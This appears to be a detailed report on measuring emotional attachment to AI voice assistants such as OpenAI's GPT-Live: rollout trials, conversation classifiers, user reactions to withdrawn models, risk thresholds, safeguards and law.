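Monitoring after launch can detect harm that is too rare or too slow to appear in a pre-launch trial, because millions of people then use the voice, some of them every day for years. But people choose whether and how much to talk to the voice, so a developer needs a fair comparison to determine what the voice caused.

### A staged rollout as an experiment

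Developers often release a feature to a few users first, usually to catch faults before widening access over days or weeks. Advanced Voice Mode went to a limited group first, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*. If the developer picks the first users at random, the rollout is also a randomised trial, with the people still waiting as the comparison group.

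Such a trial can be far larger than any a developer could run before launch. Suppose 0.15 percent of voice users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025 for ChatGPT users in general. A trial would need about 15,700 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 0.15 to 0.165 percent, it would need about 1.1 million per group, which is possible only with a product that already has tens of millions of voice users.

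The developer should randomise among people who already use voice. If only one in ten of the people offered a new voice tried it, the difference between the groups would shrink to a tenth of its size, and the trial would need about a hundred times as many people.

A two-week rollout is also too short to reveal slow effects, so the developer would have to keep a small random group on the old voice for several months. OpenAI has largely lost the chance to do this with GPT-Live, since nearly all voice users were on the new system by November. Comparing users of GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini is not an adequate substitute. GPT-Live-1 is the default for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini is the default for everyone else, and these groups differ in other ways.

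Consent is a harder problem. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. A developer could invite voice users to join a study and randomise the release date among those who accept. Comparing participants with earlier and later release dates would still be fair, though they may not be typical of voice users.

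### How OpenAI's classifiers find emotional conversations

The same paper describes the largest published study of emotional use of ChatGPT's voice, which OpenAI carried out in late 2024 alongside its trial with MIT. OpenAI ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which apparently refers to the classifications, so the study covered far fewer conversations than press reports implied.

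Each classifier in this study is a language model that answers a question about a conversation with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Phang and colleagues wrote 25 of them, in two tiers. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. The other twenty look for specific cues. Twelve concern the user, such as whether they say they prefer the chatbot to people for emotional discussions. Six concern the assistant, such as whether it calls the user "honey" or makes clingy demands, and two concern exchanges between them. The model is instructed to ignore stories the user is writing.

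A specific classifier runs only if a related broad one has returned a positive result. Most conversations have little emotional content, so this saves a great deal of computation, but any cue the broad classifiers miss goes undetected. The process is automatic. No employee read the conversations, and the study kept only the labels.

The classifiers worked on English transcripts, so they could not detect a trembling voice or a warm-sounding reply. Long conversations can also inflate the results when a classifier checks each message separately and a single "yes" flags the whole conversation. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 message in 1,000 will flag about 1 percent of harmless conversations with 10 messages and 9.5 percent of those with 100. In its platform analysis, OpenAI avoided this problem by having the model judge each conversation as a whole. It did check message by message in the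 trial, where correcting for length somewhat lowered the heaviest users' scores but left the overall pattern similar.

Phang and colleagues compared the labels with survey answers to see whether they matched what users reported. A pop-up on ChatGPT's website asked 11 questions, and 4,076 people responded. About 400 of them were heavy voice users whose conversations were mostly in English, so their answers could be matched with their labels. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the specific ones for affection, human qualities and seeking support.

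This is reasonable evidence that the classifiers pick up something users would recognise in themselves, but not that they detect harm, since a person can call ChatGPT a friend without being harmed by it. The pop-up also didn't reach people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, where Advanced Voice Mode was first available.

### A small group with a large share of emotional use

OpenAI defined a heavy user as anyone among the top 1,000 senders of Advanced Voice Mode messages on any day of the three-month study. It followed these users from the day they qualified until the study ended. About 6,000 remained after OpenAI removed those who spoke mostly in languages other than English.

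Most heavy users triggered most of the classifiers very rarely, often in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed regular emotional use, and for a few people a given cue appeared in more than half of their conversations. As a group, heavy users triggered every classifier more often than a random sample of voice users. The rates for pet names and demands by the assistant were in some cases more than twice as high.

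Over the three months, most people's emotional use stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. The decline is only slightly reassuring, because people entered the study on a day when they had talked to ChatGPT unusually often, perhaps after something upset them, and would probably have moved back towards their normal habits whatever the voice was like.

### Why heavy use and attachment go together

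Users in OpenAI's study chose how much to talk, as did participants in the trial with MIT, so loneliness may have been a cause or a result of heavy use. Transcripts would look much the same either way, and OpenAI had no information about events in users' lives that could help distinguish the two.

In the trial, people who had fewer social contacts at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more, but the correlation was only −0.09, so social contact accounts for very little of the variation in use.

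The paper has better evidence that people's needs influence how they choose to talk. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, voice triggered most of the classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text did. But when the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more emotion, and the text model showed more emotional cues than either voice. Without the trial, a developer could easily have concluded that the voice made people emotional. Phang and colleagues infer that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice. Their preliminary sample gives some reason to doubt that expressive speech attracted these people, because the older Standard Voice Mode triggered the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode did.

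Monitoring also gives little information about people who leave. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey in *Living with AI Companions*, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A developer's logs would show that those accounts had become inactive, but not whether their owners had recovered, lost interest or had a bad experience.

### How an average can hide a harmed minority

Suppose 10 million people use a voice. It makes 99 percent of them very slightly less lonely, by 0.02 standard deviations, and makes the other 1 percent much lonelier, by a full standard deviation. The average change is:

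0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The average user is therefore a little less lonely, so a developer who tracked only the average would report a small success even though 100,000 people have become much lonelier.

The remedy is to count the people who get much lonelier as well as measuring the average change. The count also requires a comparison group, since some people get lonelier in any month. If 5 percent would get much lonelier anyway, the voice would raise the share to at most about 6 percent. Detecting that increase would take at least 8,000 people per group, which is too many for most pre-launch trials but easy to recruit from the users of a popular product.

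### How many users show heightened attachment

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users and about 0.03 percent of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 percent is at least 1.2 million people. If the rate were the same among 50 million voice users, 75,000 of them would show these signs.

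The estimate depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It did not publish its detector's error rates or say whether it had corrected the estimate for them. The table uses invented error rates to show how far the true number could be from 1.2 million if OpenAI made no correction.

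| Attached users the detector flags | Other users it wrongly flags | True rate if it flags 0.15 percent of users | People among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.26% | 2.1 million |

In the first row, two thirds of the people flagged are not attached. A small change to the detector could therefore look like a large change in the number of attached users, and OpenAI warned that later estimates might not be comparable with this one.

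A weekly rate also doesn't show how long attachment lasts. The same 1.2 million people might be attached all year, which would be more worrying for each person, or a different 1.2 million might be briefly attached each week, which would affect many more people.

Emotional conversation is much more common than signs of potential attachment. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI usage study in which companionship and social or emotional issues made up 1.9 percent of messages, about 60 times the share that showed potential attachment. The two shares come from studies that used different methods, but the gap suggests that most people who discuss their feelings with ChatGPT don't meet OpenAI's criteria for concern.

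OpenAI also estimated that its October 2025 update cut inadequate replies to signs of emotional reliance by about 80 percent in ordinary use. It did not say whether fewer users were becoming attached. Better replies might reduce attachment, or they might make ChatGPT more pleasant to confide in. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same detector before and after the change.

### OpenAI's plan for GPT-Live

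When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026, it said it was introducing longer-term measurement and post-launch monitoring focused on emotional reliance, building on its 2025 research. According to the system card, OpenAI monitors GPT-Live with the same systems it uses for its text models and can use them to measure how common a problem is. OpenAI does not say in either document what it will measure, how often, what result would make it change the voice, or whether it will publish the findings. It does not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

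Growth will make those findings harder to interpret. Voice use nearly doubled in the months after the launch, and newcomers may differ from established users. Suppose 1,000 of a million established users are attached, and a million newcomers bring another 500. The number of attached users would rise by half and the rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.075 percent, even if no established user had changed. OpenAI could avoid this problem by following people who used Advanced Voice Mode before July over time and reporting on them separately.

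It would also help to ask a random sample of voice users, in a short survey every three months, how many friends they have seen in the past week. Conversations alone could show OpenAI that people were saying more affectionate things to GPT-Live, but not whether they were seeing less of other people.

### Warnings from public posts

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's conversations, but they can read what users write about them. Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about using it for therapy began to rise steadily after GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

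The researchers also built a monitoring method, PuLSE, that compares how often a topic appears in new posts with how often it appeared before, and raises an alert when the increase is too large to be chance. Its statistical test limits the total risk of a false alarm, no matter how long it runs. When the researchers ran PuLSE on the old posts in chronological order, it detected the rise in emotional engagement by October 2024. OpenAI had described emotional reliance as a possible risk that August, so an alert in October would have been early evidence that the risk was real.

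It is much less clear that the voice caused the rise. The trend in posts about AI sentience changed direction around July 30, 2024, when OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode. But the analysis allowed the trend to change only at the dates of twelve product releases, so it would have assigned even a gradual change that summer to one of those dates. Few users had the new voice at first, and ChatGPT had gained a memory feature in April, which is another possible cause.

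Reddit users are younger, more often male and better educated than the general population, and people post about what seems new or upsetting. The number of posts about attachment can therefore rise because more people are attached or because attached people have become more willing to write about it.

Lawsuits can supply detail that posts and classifiers do not. A complaint may quote months of one person's conversations and describe whether they spoke or typed and what was happening in their life at the time. But it contains one side's allegations, chosen to support a claim, and even a proven case would not show how common such harm is. An assessor can use a complaint, like a red-teaming transcript, to decide what to look for.

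### What happened when OpenAI withdrew a model

Taking a product away can reveal attachment nobody had noticed. Kirk and colleagues did this on purpose at the end of their trial. OpenAI did it on a much larger scale in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users.

Dai and colleagues found that 1,332 posts on r/ChatGPT complained about the change in the week after the release, 27.2 percent of all posts that week. At least 30.5 percent of the complaints involved emotional engagement, which makes up a far smaller share of ordinary ChatGPT use.

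On X, some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 of their English-language posts and classed about 27 percent as expressing attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. About 13 percent described depending on it for work. One user who had named the model Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Speakers of other languages reacted too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

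The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people choose their words for an audience when they protest in public. Some were also angrier about losing the choice than about losing the model. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to use the language of rights, but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. In a larger collection of about 57,000 classifiable posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that the most common theme was OpenAI's response and users' trust in it (15.3 percent), just ahead of experiences with GPT-4o itself (14.9 percent).

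OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, then scheduled its final withdrawal from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users responded by building their own versions. Building a version takes more effort than complaining, so it is stronger evidence that those users wanted the model back, but it doesn't show that wanting it harmed them.

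Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* that a review of 12 studies found that people can form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### What happened when OpenAI tried to retire a voice

In the month it replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI announced that on September 9, 2025, it would retire Standard Voice Mode, its original voice system, which chained three models together. OpenAI kept it after users objected, acknowledging that it was "special to many", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*.

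Some users described grief over losing Standard Voice Mode, although it was slower and less expressive than its replacement. An assessor who expected attachment to increase with how human a voice sounds would have predicted little of this. One user who had listened to its Cove voice for more than a year described being devastated and praised the voice as "calm, neutral, consistent." In *Advanced voice versus standard voice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another wrote of being in a "grieving state". A post in *Please don't retire standard voice* described the voice as a source of emotional and psychological support.

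The critics disagreed about what was wrong with Advanced Voice Mode. The Cove user thought it overacted and wrote that "The harder it tries to sound human, the more I notice it isn't." Another user quoted by TechRadar called its tone flat and robotic. They agreed only that they preferred the voice they were used to, so familiarity may have mattered more than any particular vocal quality. What the voice said may have mattered too, since several users complained that the new voice gave generic answers.

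These complaints can't show how many people were attached to the voice, or how long losing it would have hurt them. The dispute also overlapped with the one over GPT-4o, and some users were upset about both. In the 2024 survey, Phang and colleagues asked people whether they would be upset if ChatGPT's voice changed significantly, and heavy users were slightly more likely to say yes. Nobody appears to have surveyed those people again a year later to compare their predictions with how they felt.

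OpenAI has another chance to study how losing a voice affects people when Standard and Advanced Voice leave ChatGPT's voice settings on December 11, 2026. It could ask a random sample of the people still using them how they expect to feel, then ask how they feel and how often they see friends a week and three months after the change. If it let a randomly chosen half of the sample keep the old voice until March, it could also separate the effect of losing the voice from the effects of other events that winter.

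## Deciding whether to release the voice

Once users are attached to a voice, changing or withdrawing it can hurt them, as the protests over GPT-4o and Standard Voice Mode suggest. Mistakes therefore get harder to correct the longer the voice has been available, so a developer can't rely on monitoring alone and has to decide before launch which findings would delay the release. OpenAI once had such a rule for persuasion, but it has apparently never published one for emotional reliance.

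### The persuasion limit in OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would handle catastrophic risks. It divided persuasion into four levels by comparing a model with human persuaders.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do if safeguards didn't lower the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article | Release it |
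| Medium | About as persuasive as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Release it |
| High | About as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a country | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Neither release it nor develop it further |

GPT-4o's persuasion ratings were medium for text and low for voice, and both allowed release. The low rating fits these definitions because the voice persuaded people less than a human partner did.

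OpenAI's step from medium to high was very large, and the company called its own thresholds speculative. The typed AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments beat elite debaters, which puts it well above a randomly chosen person. But nobody knows whether it matches someone who can sway a whole country, because experimenters can't recruit such people for a comparison group. A limit is unlikely to stop a launch if nobody can test whether a model has reached it.

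OpenAI discussed emotional reliance separately, in the part of the GPT-4o system card on the model's effects on society, and set no risk levels for it. The 2023 rules prohibited releasing a voice that was too persuasive but did not cover one that made people dependent.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025. The updated framework tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, meaning that people could not cause the same harm with older tools. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

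OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It also left persuasion out of a new second tier for risks that don't yet meet the criteria but need more research. It believes many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would now rely on its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse to address persuasion.

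*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that experts disagreed about the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous to some people, such as children, even if not to everyone. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is less clearly defined than help with a weapon and hard to evaluate before release.

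The second argument is only partly convincing. Several teams have since measured changes of opinion well, although it is harder to predict how much persuasion will happen in ordinary use. Banning users under the terms of service is a sensible response to a campaign that misuses a chatbot, but it doesn't help when nobody is misusing it, as when Ruth's assistant nudges her towards accepting a pay offer.

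When OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026, its internal Safety Advisory Group therefore checked the voice against only three categories: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The group concluded that neither version could plausibly count as high in any of them without help from a larger model. In the same system card, OpenAI reported red teaming and scores for emotional reliance, including GPT-Live-1's lower score on recorded audio, but did not say what score would have delayed the launch.

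A threshold can change what a company does. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused some of the training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September, which meant the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, but the reported reasons all concern hacking and the control of powerful models, so there is little sign the new version will cover attachment.

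### Thresholds for manipulation at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has since returned to persuasion under the name "harmful manipulation". The term appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document published in May to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework's main examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of risk for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release.

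Google does have a threshold, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in September 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe harm more likely. Google then has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body has to agree before Google releases the model.

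The phrase "over the course of interactions" in Google's definition could include influence that builds up through repeated use. But Google classifies the threshold under misuse, meaning harm that someone intends to cause with the model. A voice that makes lonely people dependent because it is pleasant and always available would not meet the threshold, and Google's framework has no level for attachment.

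Google also lets assessors consider rival products, on the reasoning that releasing a model adds less risk if a similar one with weaker safeguards is already on the market. That makes some sense for weapons, since a terrorist needs only one source of help. It would work badly for attachment, because every developer could use the others' products to justify its own release, and each new voice may reach people the existing ones did not.

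The research behind the threshold includes nine Google studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures efficacy, which is whether the model changes what people believe or do, and propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, with or without instructions to do so. Success in one area, such as finance, did not predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. A developer who finds that a voice can't shift views on tax should therefore not assume that it can't influence someone's decision about a job or a family member.

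These studies did not settle anything about voice. In March 2026, King listed audio among the subjects Google planned to investigate next.

### Should attachment have a threshold?

Attachment would probably not meet OpenAI's five criteria for identifying catastrophic risks, because it develops slowly and even a very harmful voice is unlikely to kill or gravely injure thousands of people. Less severe harms can still justify delaying a release, just as a car maker would delay a model over a defect that could kill far fewer people. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many such harms, and that work could include a release threshold for attachment.

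One objection to such a limit is that attachment isn't harmful in itself. Someone may be fond of a voice, miss it when it's gone and be no worse off for having used it. A limit on fondness would punish developers for making something people like. This is a good reason to set the limit on outcomes such as loneliness, contact with friends and compulsive use, and to treat separation distress as a warning sign to investigate.

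A second objection is that the measures are too crude. A fixed pass mark on OpenAI's emotional reliance score would be close to meaningless, because the test changes and a developer could reach the mark by making the model colder. A multi-week trial is harder to game, but slower and far more expensive.

Delaying a release also has a drawback. GPT-Live interrupts people less than its predecessor did and scored better on self-harm, so holding it back for three months would have left users with a voice that was worse in both respects.

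Even so, experience of product launches seems to strengthen the case for a threshold. A company most wants to sell the voice that people enjoy most in a short test, and Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that such a test overstates the voice's lasting appeal. If nobody has written down beforehand what counts as a bad result, the company will tend to dismiss a disappointing number in the final week as noise.

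### A rule that rewards larger trials

OpenAI described GPT-Live-1's lower score on emotional reliance as not statistically significant. If "no significant difference" were the rule for releasing a product, developers could pass more easily by testing fewer people or prompts, because smaller tests are less likely to find a significant difference.

Medical researchers avoid this with a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the worsening lies below that margin. A small trial produces a wide interval, so the treatment usually fails the test.

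Suppose a developer compares a new voice with the old one and will accept an increase in loneliness of less than 0.1 standard deviations. The results below are invented.

| Estimated increase in loneliness | People per group | 95 percent interval | "No significant difference" rule | Margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | −0.23 to 0.33 | Release | Wait |
| 0.05 | 1,570 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Release | Wait |
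| 0.02 | 1,570 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Release | Release |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Wait | Release |

With 1,570 people per group, a voice that truly makes no difference has an 80 percent chance of passing. In the last row, the developer would release a voice that it knows makes people slightly lonelier. This may look wrong, but the rule only checks that any increase in loneliness is smaller than the margin, so someone has to defend the choice of margin.

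Even a margin of 0.1 standard deviations can allow harm to many people. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve, 5 percent of users count as very lonely, and the voice makes everyone lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations. The share who are very lonely then rises to about 6.1 percent, or roughly 560,000 more people among 50 million users. Halving the margin reduces that figure to about 270,000 but requires a trial four times as large.

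No trial of this size can rule out severe harm to one user in 1,000, so a staged rollout needs its own stopping limit, also written in advance. The rollout should stop if the number of people who get much worse exceeds the number in the comparison group by more than that limit.

Who applies these limits also matters. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI could send results on emotional attachment through the same process without calling them catastrophic.

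### Safeguards and the evidence for them

If a voice fails, the assessor can ask for changes and test it again, although there is little evidence that most of the usual safeguards work.

A less intimate default manner has the best support. In Kirk and colleagues' text trial, people became less attached to cold models than to warm ones, though the cold models were colder than most companies would want to sell. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so making a very warm voice moderately warm might increase attachment. The developer would have to test whether the new manner is safer.

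*Limits on claims of feeling* would stop a voice from telling Ruth that it missed her. They are easy to check in transcripts, and users would probably lose little. Their effect on reliance is unknown. Kirk and colleagues varied claims of feeling only together with other friendly behaviour. A developer could test the effect by giving two groups the same voice and forbidding claims of feeling in only one.

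*Break reminders* usually depend on session length, so they can miss people who have short conversations every day. Ruth talks for half an hour a day, so a reminder after three hours would never reach her. It also wouldn't have reached people who kept to the short daily conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A reminder triggered by weeks of daily emotional conversations would make more sense. It might still backfire, since users could take a friendly voice's suggestion to rest as another sign that it cares.

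*Live checks* examine a conversation as it happens. In GPT-Live, they can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI does not say whether emotional reliance can trigger any of these responses.

False alarms limit what such a check can safely do. Suppose 18 in every 100,000 conversations contain a reply that encourages unhealthy attachment. A check that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly reacts to 1 in 1,000 other conversations would intervene about 116 times, about 100 of them by mistake. That error rate may be acceptable if the check only steers the next sentence, but it is too high to justify hanging up on someone who is lonely.

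Training can also improve replies, as it did in the October 2025 update, which OpenAI worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. It is still unknown whether better replies make people less reliant.

### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested it and called it an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the product failed in five key areas.

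In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect that the chatbot would not act like their child's friend. In the group's tests, it behaved much like the previous version in this respect.

That same August, one of OpenAI's text models had scored well on emotional reliance in the company's own test for teenagers. Both results could be right, because a reply can pass that test and still sound like a friend's. The contrast is a good reason to let outsiders test a product with the settings users will get. Neither result shows how attached teenagers become, or whether they respond differently to a voice.

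### What the law requires before launch

Laws on companion chatbots mostly require warnings and crisis plans. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, regardless of how the company markets it. A general assistant with a humanlike voice and a memory could therefore qualify. The law exempts stand-alone voice-activated devices, such as smart speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

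SB 243 requires operators to have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal users, and it requires operators to remind all users, including adults, every three hours that the companion isn't human. Neither law, as passed, requires developers to test before launch whether users become attached, though developers should check for later amendments.

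Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban also covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A voice designed to plead with isolated pensioners not to hang up might be illegal, but one that people simply come to depend on probably isn't. The ban does not prescribe a test developers could use to determine which kind they have.

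In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of humanlike AI services to assess safety when they launch a service or when it reaches a certain size. Providers would also have to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and they could not make replacing social contact or inducing addiction a design goal.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The commission has not set rules, but the companies' answers could show how much unpublished testing they do.

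### What a credible pre-launch report should disclose

For most adult users, then, the decision rests largely with the developer, and outsiders can judge it only by what the developer publishes. A report on a new voice should include at least:

- the result that would have delayed the launch, and the date when the developer wrote it down
- the version tested, and any later change to its voice, manner or memory
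- how many red teamers took part, how long each used the voice, and whether any of them kept it for weeks
- the length and size of any trial, how many people dropped out, and the results with confidence intervals, including how many people got much worse and how people felt after losing the voice
- the number of prompts behind each emotional reliance score, how often the grader agreed with clinicians, and whether anyone listened to the replies
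- the absolute size of any persuasive effect, measured in speech
- separate results for teenagers and for people who were lonely at the start
- which safeguards are on by default, and how often live checks miss a problem or interrupt for no reason
- what the developer will monitor after launch, what finding would make it change the voice, and when it will publish the results
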